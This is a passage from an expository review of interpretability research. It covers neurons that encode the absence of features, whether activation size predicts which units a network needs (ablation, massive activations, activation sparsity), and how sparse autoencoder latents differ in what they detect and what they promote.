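The positive input can also come from an average over the previous layer or from the neuron's constant. If our neuron had a constant of 3 and no weight on the coat detector, it would reach 3 on every photograph without a spaniel's snout, including kitchens and bridges, and its gallery would look like a random selection. The version with a constant input is the oldest. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) explains that in the all-or-nothing model neurons Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943, computing NOT takes an excitatory input that is always on and an inhibitory input that can cancel it.

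### A motion detector and a green pixel

Rightward motion excites some neurons in the fruit fly's visual system, and leftward motion inhibits them. An approaching predator appears to expand, which produces motion in several directions at once. Subtracting leftward motion from rightward motion helps the fly distinguish this pattern from plain rightward motion. The standard model of this computation is the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector.

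Hesse and colleagues built a small version by hand. Its first layer compares two video frames and has one channel for rightward motion and one for leftward motion. The first output subtracts leftward from rightward motion, and the second averages the two. If each direction present contributes 1, purely rightward motion gives outputs of 1 and 0.5, while motion in both directions gives 0 and 1. The frames that most activate the first output show rightward motion, and integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, also highlights the rightward motion. Neither shows that adding leftward motion would switch the output off.

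Their second network learned to detect an absence during training. It sorted 32 by 32 pixel images by whether they contained a green pixel. Every image had 8 to 12 coloured pixels that were not green, and half also had one green pixel. The neurons had no bias terms, so the output for "no green pixel" needed a positive input. Training gave it a positive weight on a channel that responds to red and blue pixels, and a negative weight on a channel that responds to green. This output averaged 0.22 on images without a green pixel, and adding a green pixel lowered it to −0.11.

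The patches that most activate this output show red and blue pixels, which are equally common in both classes, so the patches reveal only the part of the computation that doesn't help to tell the classes apart. The "green pixel" output also learned to subtract for red pixels, although this doesn't help to separate the classes either, so a network can encode an absence that has no obvious use. The network didn't always learn the task. The results come from the best of five training runs, which is enough to show that training can produce such a neuron.

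### Looking at the lowest values and at other classes

One remedy is to look for the inputs that give a neuron its lowest value, either by adjusting an image step by step or by searching a dataset. The search has to use the pre-activation, because ReLU turns every negative value into zero and so hides which input is lowest. In the green-pixel network, this search finds the green pixel. *Feature Visualization* had already mentioned that optimization can produce "a very negative example as well", but treated this as a way to get more varied pictures.

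Minimizing a neuron's activation can mislead when its negative values carry as much information as its positive ones. Hesse and colleagues warn that with an activation function such as tanh, which is symmetric around zero, a strongly negative value may encode the presence of a feature. The same must hold for gated neurons, because the sign of their activation can't be interpreted without the write weights.

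The other remedy changes the inputs used for attribution. An attribution map shows how much each part of an image raised or lowered a score, so it can't highlight a green pixel in an image that has none. Non-target attribution computes the map for one class's score on images from other classes. In an image with a green pixel, that pixel gets a clear negative attribution for the "no green pixel" score.

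Computing attributions for all thousand classes on every image takes a lot of compute, so Hesse and colleagues suggest first using minimization to find candidate images. They tried this on ResNet-50, an image classifier, by taking the source images of each channel's ten least-activating patches. The average negative attribution was 178, compared with 112 for random images. Because the figure for random images is also high, a negative attribution doesn't prove an encoded absence. Some of that figure may reflect real suppression, but integrated gradients is also noisy.

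### Pasting patches into photographs

Earlier work had found some evidence of inhibition in real image networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that curve detectors in InceptionV1 have positive weights from earlier detectors of similar curves and negative weights from detectors of opposing ones. The network also has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other. But these few well-studied circuits don't show how common such inhibition is.

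Hesse and colleagues tested the last layer of three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. For each channel, they took the 100 images that activated it most, pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each, and measured the activation again. The table gives the averages over all channels.

| Classifier | No patch | Random patch | Least-activating patch | Most-activating patch |
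|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

Any patch hides part of the photograph, creates artificial edges and makes the image slightly unlike the training data. The random patches control for these effects. In VGG19, they lowered the average by 0.30, while the least-activating patches lowered it by 2.04, so most of the drop depends on what the patch shows.

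In ViT-B/16, a transformer, the token that summarizes the image hardly reacted to the patches, so Hesse and colleagues used the lowest value among all the image's tokens instead. A patch chosen for its low values is likely to lower that minimum wherever it is placed, so this result is weaker evidence than the other two.

The VGG19 and ResNet-50 results have a related weakness. Each figure is an average of pre-ReLU values over all positions in the image. With patches of 64 by 64 pixels, the VGG19 average fell to −0.38, which would be impossible after ReLU. Part of the drop may therefore come from strongly negative values at the patch, which a later ReLU could set to zero, rather than from a weaker response to the rest of the photograph.

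The least-activating patches had a significantly different effect from random ones in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues conclude that most channels encode absences. This is correct by their definition, but they deliberately picked the most suppressive patches in the dataset, so we should expect some effect in nearly every channel. In ResNet-50, the effect was large in the first and last of the four blocks they tested and much smaller in the middle two.

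Hesse and colleagues also checked whether suppression changes predictions. For each photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the most important channel in the penultimate layer and pasted its eight least-activating patches along the border. The prediction changed for 84% of photographs, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that suppresses a dog channel may also add evidence for another class, for example by showing a monkey. When they ruled out any increase in a neuron's activation, the prediction changed for 8.2% of photographs with the suppressing patches and 3.5% with random ones. Suppression alone therefore has a much smaller effect, though they regard this as a conservative estimate because they chose the patches using only one channel.

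Judging by their suppressive patches, channels that matter for one class often seemed to encode the absence of closely related classes. For example, a channel that responds to Border Collies had low values on Leonbergers, another long-haired breed, which would help the network tell similar breeds apart. This evidence comes from three illustrated channels, for which the researchers hand-picked three coherent patches out of eight. The full sets for two of the channels were more mixed.

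### What "NOT" meant in earlier labels

Some earlier neuron labels contained NOT. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection from single concepts to logical formulas, which were matched against the top 0.5% of each neuron's activations. One neuron in a scene classifier was labelled "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Network Dissection had labelled another "bullring", but the formula showed that the neuron responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Of 88 neurons with a meaningful formula, 10 had one of the form "this AND NOT that".

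In these formulas, NOT describes where high activations occur, and the excluded concept need not suppress the neuron. A neuron with a positive weight on muddy brown water and a weight of zero on blue would be most active on water that isn't blue, so it could get the same label even though adding blue to the image would not lower its activation.

The patch test supports this distinction. Hesse and colleagues tested the VGG19 channels for which Mu and Andreas's method produced a NOT by pasting in patches that showed the excluded concept. The average activation was 2.51, almost the same as the 2.53 with random patches. In ResNet-50, the average was 0.15 with both kinds of patch.

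Later versions of the method use the same kind of NOT. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) produces a separate formula for each of several activation ranges, but it leaves out activations of zero, the value a ReLU gives every fully suppressed input. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces human annotations with a model's but still computes AND NOT by comparing marked regions.

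### A bias that survived its correction

Overlooking an absence can matter in practice. In a public dataset of skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches often appear beside benign lesions, and a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is benign. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this bias by adding a coloured patch to every benign training image and no malignant ones.

The usual correction adds a training penalty when the attribution for the correct class falls on the patch. Only benign images had patches, so the penalty applied only to the "benign" score. The patch could still lower the "malignant" score. The extended correction also penalizes attribution for "malignant" that falls on the patch in benign images. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs.

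| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data, no correction | 4 | 99 | 0 |
| Biased data, usual correction | 66 | 88 | 17 |
| Biased data, extended correction | 74 | 88 | 43 |
| Unbiased data | 84 | 77 | – |

After the usual correction, the classifier looked fairly accurate on images without patches, averaging 77%. But adding a patch to the malignant images made it miss 83% of them. It had learned to call a lesion malignant partly because there was no patch, and attribution maps confirmed that the patch lowered the "malignant" score.

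The extended correction raised average accuracy on images without patches to 81%, the same as for a classifier trained on unbiased data. It clearly reduced the reliance on absence but left a good deal of it in place, since a patch still cut accuracy on malignant lesions from 88% to 43% (last column). Hesse and colleagues take the matching averages as a sign that they had removed the bias, which this drop doesn't support. The gain was smaller in a transformer classifier. On a test set with the bias reversed, so that only malignant images had patches, the extended correction raised the transformer's average accuracy from 56% to 60%, compared with a rise from 41% to 59% in the main experiment.

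### Limits, and a case outside image classification

The definition of encoded absence assumes that we can add a concept to an input without changing anything else. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this is an idealization, because a pasted patch always covers something, and removing an object from a photograph means filling the gap. They compared pasted patches with additions made in the same way as the training data. In the green-pixel network, both methods lowered the output from 0.22 to −0.11. In the skin-lesion classifier, the "malignant" score fell from −0.06 to −0.98 with a pasted patch and to −0.73 with the more faithful addition, so pasting gave the right direction but overstated the size of the drop.

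They also assume that concepts line up with single neurons. If a concept is spread over many neurons, the definition still works with a direction in place of a neuron, but they didn't test this. All their experiments are on image classification.

Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) describe neurons that signal absence in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*. They found these neurons in LLaVA-v1.5, a model with gated neurons that answers questions about images. They asked it, for example, whether a dog was lying on a bed when the photograph showed the dog in a meadow. Some neurons' activations differed clearly between words that had a counterpart in the image and words that didn't, and were generally stronger for words that didn't.

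Kim and colleagues zero-ablated 900 of these neurons, about 0.26% of the total. Accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "no" fell from 48.0% to 41.5%, compared with 48.5% when they ablated 900 random neurons. Doubling the selected neurons' activations raised accuracy to 50.5%. These neurons therefore help the model detect that something is missing, but Kim and colleagues did not trace their inputs, so it's unclear whether they work by the same subtraction as the neurons in image classifiers.

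## Are the most active neurons the ones a network needs?

The size of a neuron's activation is a poor guide to how much damage removing it will do. Researchers have tested this by ablating groups of units and measuring how much worse the network performs. Removing very active units often ruins a model, but removing units with small activations can ruin one too. Some of the largest activations in language models are nearly constant, so they carry almost no information about the input.

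### Selectivity and size in image networks

The early experiments tested units' selectivity rather than the size of their activations. A unit is selective for a class if it is more active on images of that class than on other images. Suppose one unit averages 0.5 on photographs of juncos (small songbirds) and 0.1 on other images, while another averages 9.0 on juncos and 8.9 on other images. The first unit is less active but more selective, because its two averages differ by 0.4 and the second unit's differ by 0.1.

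In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos and colleagues (2018) ablated units in image classifiers and found that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell without it. Zhou and colleagues replied the same year that much of the damage doesn't show up in overall accuracy, because a unit may matter to only a few classes. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, an ablation that cuts accuracy on just one class from 80% to zero lowers overall accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points.

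Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested selectivity and activation magnitude together in four image networks. For each class, they divided a layer's units into four bands by selectivity, then split each band into four by average activation over all images, giving 16 equal-sized groups. For each group, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to predict the class from the group's activations. They also zero-ablated each group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

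The probes did well both on groups that were highly selective for the class and on groups that strongly preferred other classes. Ablating the groups that preferred other classes didn't affect the network's ability to recognize the class, so a probe can find information that the network doesn't use for that purpose. In all four networks, the most damaging group to ablate was the most selective and most active one. In one layer of AlexNet, ablating it lowered the rank of the correct answer, "bookcase", by nearly 300 places. The damage jumped at this group instead of rising gradually towards it. Hayne and colleagues suggest that this is why Zhou and colleagues found only a weak link between selectivity and damage, since an average over all highly selective units mixes strong effects with weak ones.

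This result supports activation size as a guide to which units matter, at least in combination with selectivity. But zero ablation changes a very active unit's activation more than a quiet one's, so the intervention was larger for the active groups. The measure of selectivity also depends on scale, because a unit that averages 0.4 on a class cannot score above 0.4, even if it responds only to that class. The experiment removed units in groups, so it doesn't show that the most active unit within a group matters most.

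### Seven rankings of a language model's weights

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in five language models. They ranked all of each model's rows of weights by estimated importance, using seven methods. Each row produces one number, and zeroing the row removes that number from the computation. They zeroed a share of rows from the bottom or the top of each ranking, then measured perplexity on Wikipedia text without retraining the model.

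The simplest rankings ordered rows randomly, by the average size of their weights, or by the average size of their output (mean activation). Another adapted Wanda, a model-compression score that combines the size of the weights with the size of their inputs. Two used attribution methods, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which estimate how much each row contributes to the prediction. The last averaged the ranks from these two. The table gives the perplexity of LLaMA-3.1-8B, which was 10.6 before any removal.

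| Ranking | Lowest 10% removed | Lowest 30% removed | Highest 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40,100 | 762,286 | 101 |
| Weight size | 2,190,000 | 1,050,000 | 21,800 |
| Wanda, adapted to rows | 20,028 | 360,083 | 38,100 |
| Mean activation | 8,689 | 139,874 | 715,000 |
| LRP | 219 | 830 | 611,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.3 | 97.8 | 653,000 |
| LRP and integrated gradients | 16.2 | 66.1 | 3,260,000 |

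Guessing uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 128,000. Removing the 30% of rows with the lowest mean activation therefore made the model slightly worse than uniform guessing. Choosing the rows by integrated gradients worked far better, but average accuracy on eight tests still fell from 67% to 38%. The models with very high perplexity scored about 30%.

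Mean activation was also one of the most repeatable rankings. When Eswar and colleagues computed it from 8 short passages and again from 128, the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.994, compared with 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.913 for LRP. A researcher choosing the most stable of these three rankings would have picked mean activation. The adapted Wanda score was even more stable, at 0.9998, but did worse than mean activation.

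The last column of the table shows that removing the 5% of rows with the highest mean activation destroyed the model about as thoroughly as removing the top 5% by either attribution method. Removing a random 5% did much less damage, with a perplexity of 101 in one set of runs and 5,647 in another. So the most active rows include many that the model needs, but mean activation also places many needed rows at the bottom of the ranking. Eswar and colleagues conclude that mean activation does not track causal importance, which is too strong for the top of the ranking.

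Mean activation did better than attribution in one case, Gemma-3-12B. Removing the 10% of rows with the lowest mean activation left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while choosing rows by integrated gradients raised it to 57.1 and by LRP to 36.3. The advantage disappeared as more rows were removed, with mean activation's perplexity rising to 680 at 15% and about 39 trillion at 20%. One possible reason for the early advantage is that Gemma-3-12B also processes images. Eswar and colleagues count 499 weight matrices in its 38 blocks, while the other four models have exactly seven per block. If the extra matrices belong to the part that handles images, text never activates them, and removing their rows doesn't affect perplexity on text.

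### One ranking across unlike layers

Each ranking pooled the rows of all layers into a single list. Activations have no common scale across layers, so a pooled ranking by size may remove too many rows from some layers and too few from others. Such a ranking can do badly even if it orders the rows within each layer well.

Eswar and colleagues tested whether it matters which rows an attribution method picks within each layer. They removed as many rows from each layer as the method had, but picked them at random. With LRP's proportions, perplexity in LLaMA-3.1-8B rose to 459 for random rows, compared with 830 for the rows LRP chose. At this level of removal, LRP's entire advantage over mean activation could therefore come from how it distributed the removals across layers. Integrated gradients did better than random selection, with a perplexity of 97.8 for its own rows and 1,301 for random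 rows in the same proportions. The pattern was the same for both methods in Qwen3-8B.

Even the control with a perplexity of 1,301 did about 100 times better than mean activation. Removing rows by mean activation added 9.5 to the average prediction error (the logarithm of perplexity). Removing the rows chosen by integrated gradients added 2.2, and removing random rows from each layer in the same proportions as integrated gradients added 4.8. Matching the layer proportions therefore closes nearly two-thirds of the gap between mean activation and integrated gradients, even though the rows within each layer are random. The controls don't include mean activation ranked separately within each layer.

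The rows are also of different kinds. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, two-thirds of them belong to gated neurons. Each of these neurons has two rows, one for its gate and one for its plain sum, and zeroing either one silences the neuron. The remaining rows belong to attention layers or to the matrices that write the MLP blocks' output into the residual stream. For a gate row, the size of the output is a poor measure of the neuron's activation. A gate that is usually near −10 has a very large output by this measure, but its neuron is almost always off.

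The experiment is good evidence against ranking all of a model's parts together by output size to decide which to delete, but weaker evidence against comparing neurons within one layer by their activations.

### Huge values that hardly change

Some values in a language model's residual stream are far larger than the rest. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a value a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state. These values are coordinates of the residual stream, not activations of MLP neurons.

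"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" lists a largest value of 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median is 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 values counted as massive in the short texts examined. They always occurred in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. The content of the text made little difference to the largest value, which averaged 2,557 across 100 texts with a standard deviation of 141, or about 6%. In LLaMA2-13B, the variation was about 1%.

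Sun and colleagues then replaced the massive activations at the layer where they first appear with either zero or their average values over other texts. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and averaged accuracy over five tests.

| Model | Replacement | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | none | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | average | 5.47 | 68.94% |
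| LLaMA2-13B | none | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | average | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of values near the median had no effect on performance. The massive activations are therefore among the most important values in the model when measured by zero ablation, but they hardly matter when measured by mean ablation. They are an extreme version of neuron C in the "Paris" and "Rome" example, a constant that the model depends on.

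A constant activation can matter through its effect on attention. In the layers after a massive activation appears, later tokens attend mostly to the tokens that carry one. Those tokens contribute nearly the same information each time, so the model in effect adds a fixed vector to its attention output. Sun and colleagues compare this to a bias, the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum. When they trained a GPT-2 model with an explicit bias of this kind in its attention layers, it did not develop massive activations.

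Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the replacement test on many more models, this time with the special token that normally marks the start of a text. The table shows some of the resulting perplexities on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
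| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Replacing the massive activations with their averages was harmless in all of these models, but setting them to zero badly damaged some and barely affected others. Gemma 3 models produce values above 65,536, too large for a common 16-bit number format, yet the 12-billion-parameter version works almost as well without its massive activations. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to distinguish the massive activations a model depends on from those it can do without.

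Reducing the influence of massive activations can even improve accuracy slightly. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations arise in a single layer, after which the affected token's state points in nearly the same direction whatever the text. They partly masked the coordinates that normalization amplifies most before the state enters attention. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.5% on a set of school science questions and from 53.8% to 54.3% on a broad knowledge test.

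### How a moderate value produces a massive one

Massive activations are coordinates of the hidden state, but MLP neurons produce them. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) traced them in LLaMA-3.2-3B to a fixed set of gated neurons, whose gates are strongly positive on the tokens that attract attention and negative on other tokens. Multiplying the gate by the neuron's ungated weighted sum makes the activations larger still.

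*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the process one step further back in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The researchers fed the model random tokens and looked at the normalized state entering the second MLP block. On the first token of one sequence, coordinate 894 had a value of 8.8, and every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude. The block turned this state into an output with values near 400.

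The arithmetic of a gated neuron explains the jump. Suppose coordinate 894 has the value x and dominates the input. The gate is then roughly g·x and the plain sum roughly u·x, where g and u are the neuron's two read weights for that coordinate. If the gate is large and positive, SiLU leaves it almost unchanged, so:

activation ≈ g · u · x²

Doubling x quadruples the activation. Mao and colleagues calculated how strongly each neuron responds quadratically to coordinate 894. When they squared each neuron's coefficient, neuron 1417 accounted for 99.98% of the total. Its write weights are concentrated on a few coordinates, so only a few coordinates of the state become massive.

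To check that coordinate 894 was responsible, they gave the block random numbers as input and swapped the largest one into that position. The output had massive activations, but not when they swapped the same number into coordinate 0 or 1742 instead. The size of an input value therefore mattered far more in coordinate 894 than in the others, because the neuron's weights for that coordinate are unusually large.

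### Searching for critical units with noise

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of units whose removal cripples a model. They added random noise to the model's input 100 times and scored each unit by how much its activation changed on average. Then they zeroed the highest-scoring units one after another until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

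Zeroing between 3 and 45 units was enough to make each of 21 models collapse. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, zeroing seven units raised perplexity from 5.41 to 3.86 million and reduced accuracy to zero on all seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. Models usually worked almost normally with several of the units zeroed, then collapsed when one more was zeroed. Zeroing each unit on its own would have missed most of this effect.

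Qin and colleagues compared their method with a ranking by activation size in three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. Removing up to 1,000 of the most active units raised perplexity only modestly, though it did more harm than removing random units. They conclude that activation size reflects "computational load rather than functional criticality".

The comparison is weaker evidence against activation magnitude than it seems, because the noise score also measures a change in activation. Rescaling a unit would change its score even if the model's function stayed the same.

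Most of the critical units are outputs of the matrix that writes an MLP block's result back to the state, so they are not MLP neurons. Massive activations arise at the same place. The critical units were also the same for every text longer than ten tokens, in five languages, as we would expect if they carried constants. Heavy noise might give a unit a very high score by stopping a massive activation from forming. Replacing the units' activations with their averages would test this conjecture. If the models still worked normally, the search would have found constants the models need rather than units that process the text.

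### Skipping small activations

The best evidence that activation size shows which neurons a network needs comes from efforts to run language models faster. If a ReLU neuron's activation is zero, the computer can skip its write weights without changing the output. In *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues also skipped neurons with small non-zero activations. In OPT-6.7B, an older ReLU model, they could skip more than 60% of the neurons on each input and lose less than 5% of accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday physics.

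Newer models have almost no activations of exactly zero. Song and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B and Phi-2 lost a lot of accuracy on the same questions when fewer than 20% of neurons were skipped based on activation size. But Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, found little loss when they zeroed the smallest 40% to 50% of inputs to each weight matrix in Llama, Llama 3 and Mistral models. They removed inputs throughout the model, not only MLP neurons, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

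Song and colleagues (MLSys 2026) compared activation size with several attribution scores. They scored the models' free-form answers to questions with BLEU, which measures how closely an answer matches a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100. The Phi-2 column shows results for skipping only MLP neurons, while the Llama columns also include attention heads.

| Kept by | Phi-2, 50% kept | Llama-3-8B, 50% kept | Llama-3-8B, 90% kept |
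|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size | 24.1 | 13.6 | 15.0 |
| Gradient | – | 1.4 | 10.8 |
| Gradient × activation | 20.2 | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Corrected gradient × activation | 33.2 | 24.5 | 29.3 |
| Nothing skipped | 33.9 | 26.5 | 26.5 |

Ranking neurons by sensitivity alone (the gradient) worked worst. Ranking them by gradient times activation, which estimates the effect of zeroing one neuron, worked better than ranking by activation size when only 10% of Llama's neurons were skipped, but much worse when half were. The estimate assumes that everything else stays the same, which isn't true when half the neurons are skipped.

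The corrected score won clearly, but it has activation size built in. For a neuron with activation a, it is:

a × ∂y/∂a + ½ × |a| × √(sum of the squared gradients in the layer)

The square root is the same for every neuron in a layer, so the second term is activation size multiplied by a constant. Phi-2 has 10,240 neurons in each MLP block. If all their gradients were equally large, the second term would be about 50 times the first, and the corrected ranking would nearly match a ranking by size. The big difference between the two in the table must come from gradients concentrated in a few neurons or from some other difference between the procedures. Either way, the result doesn't show that activation size is useless for this purpose. Song and colleagues also found that keeping the same share of neurons in every layer always worked better than using one threshold for the whole model, which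 fits the layer-matched control in LLaMA-3.1-8B.

Wanda, a method for removing single weights, is another success that relies partly on activation size. Mingjie Sun and colleagues introduced it in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2024). Wanda scores a weight by its magnitude times the typical magnitude of the input it multiplies. A weight of 0.1 on an input that is usually about 20 scores 2, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of about 1 scores 0.5. This is sensible because removing a weight changes the sum it belongs to by exactly the weight times the input. Activation size is therefore only one factor in the score, and the other, the weight, measures how sensitive the sum is to that input. Wanda's poor results in the comparison of seven rankings are little evidence of how well the original method works, because Eswar and colleagues used it to remove whole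 rows, ranking them by the sum of their weights' scores.

### Why skipping small values doesn't make the largest one important

A small activation limits how much a neuron can contribute, but a large one doesn't guarantee that it contributes anything. Suppose we skip a set of neurons whose activations are all at most δ in magnitude, and let s be each neuron's sensitivity. To a first approximation:

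|change in output| ≤ δ × (sum of |s| over the skipped neurons)

If δ is small enough, the change is small unless one of the individual sensitivities is enormous. But a large activation doesn't guarantee a large change, as with neuron A in the "Paris" and "Rome" example.

The skipped neurons also tend to cancel one another. If 1,000 neurons each have an activation of 0.02 and a weight of either +0.5 or −0.5 on the logit difference, each contributes 0.01 in one direction or the other. The total is typically about 0.3 if the signs are random, but 10 if they all agree. So skipping many small activations can be almost harmless or very harmful, and we can't tell which from their size alone.

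Accuracy can also stay the same when the ranking is wrong. A rule that skips small activations would drop neuron B, at −0.17, long before neuron A. Dropping B would lower the logit difference by 0.68, while dropping A would lower it by only 0.08. But without B the difference would still be 1.88 in favour of "Paris", so the model's measured accuracy would not fall.

Finally, these methods test only how neurons are divided into those kept and those skipped. To work well, a method that keeps the most active 40% has to include nearly all the neurons that matter for the current input. If half the neurons it kept were useless, the model would run more slowly than necessary but answer just as well, and the most active neuron could be one of the useless ones.

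## Does the problem remain for sparse autoencoder latents?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) largely because single neurons are so hard to interpret. An SAE rewrites a network's state as a sum of learned directions, and its latents avoid several of the problems neurons have. Only a few latents are active on any one token, and ideally each one stands for a single concept. In the common designs, activations are never negative, so a latent with an activation of zero is off. Many SAEs also keep every latent's direction at length 1, which prevents activations from being rescaled arbitrarily. A latent with an activation of 3 then always adds a vector of length 3.

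But the length of a vector doesn't determine its effect on the output. For a state x, an SAE computes:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z holds the latents' activations, σ is a function that sets most of them to zero, and x̂ is the reconstructed state. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) points out that a latent's encoder weights and decoder direction have different roles, much like a neuron's read and write weights. Standard training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, but not a latent's effect on the model's output, so a latent can accurately track something in the state that later layers barely use.

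Liu and Deng compared pairs of latents that were active at the same position and wrote vectors of matching norm. In each pair, the decoder direction of one latent favoured a coherent set of tokens, such as "ice", "frozen" and "freezer", while the other favoured no such set. They zero-ablated each latent and measured the change in the logit of its most favoured token. Across 16 rounds of this test on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the latents with a coherent set of tokens, and between 0.02 and 0.13 for their partners. This measure is biased towards the first group, because a latent with no coherent set may instead change many logits slightly or influence where later layers attend. Still, two contributions of equal size can have very different effects on a given logit.

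### Latents that detect and latents that promote

Researchers often use SAEs for steering, raising a latent's activation to push the model's text towards a concept. They usually choose the latent by looking at the texts that activate it most. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) tested whether this is a good way to choose.

They first multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the model's output weights to list the 20 tokens it should promote most. A latent's input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplified the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list rose, adjusting for its rank.

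One latent in layer 8 was strongly active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount made the model produce a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

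Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Latents in the layers between scored low on both, and few latents anywhere scored high on both. Top-activating examples are therefore least helpful for choosing latents to steer with in the late layers, where steering with single latents works best.

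Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in each generated text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This test is somewhat circular, because the same list of tokens defines both the output score and success. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is more independent. It combines ratings for whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The table gives scores for Gemma-2-9B.

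| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, AxBench's published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, new run without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that selecting latents by output improves the score two- to threefold, but they are comparing their selected latents with the published result. Compared with their own run without selection, the score rose by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. Prompting the model works much better than steering with latents, with or without selection.

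Descriptions of latents have the same weakness. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared descriptions based on the texts that most activate a latent with descriptions based on the tokens it promotes. To test a description against inputs, they had a language model write sentences that should or should not activate the latent. To test it against outputs, they generated a set of texts while amplifying the latent, did the same for two other latents, and asked a language model which set fit the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

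For latents in Gemma-2's residual stream, descriptions from top-activating texts passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for descriptions from the decoder direction and 55% for those from observed changes in the logits. On the input test, descriptions from activating texts did better, passing about 57% of the time, compared with 53% for descriptions that combined the two output methods. Descriptions that combined all three methods did best on both tests. The margins are modest, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy.

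In one of their examples, a feature that is active mainly in passages about business and competition promotes the word "war". Its top-activating texts would suggest a label such as "business competition", and its output a label such as "warfare". Both are needed to see that it promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The team also compared 100 pairs of input and output descriptions by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. Even then, the two descriptions were similar in only 41 pairs. In 23, the output description was a more general version of the input one, and in another 23 the two described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 had no clear relation.

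Some latents, called dead latents, have no top-activating texts because nothing in the dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on what such latents would promote, and activated 62% of the dead latents they tested in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP blocks. Many of the activating prompts were just a start-of-text marker and one other token. An activation of zero throughout a large dataset can therefore reflect the choice of texts.

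### Ranking latents by how active they are

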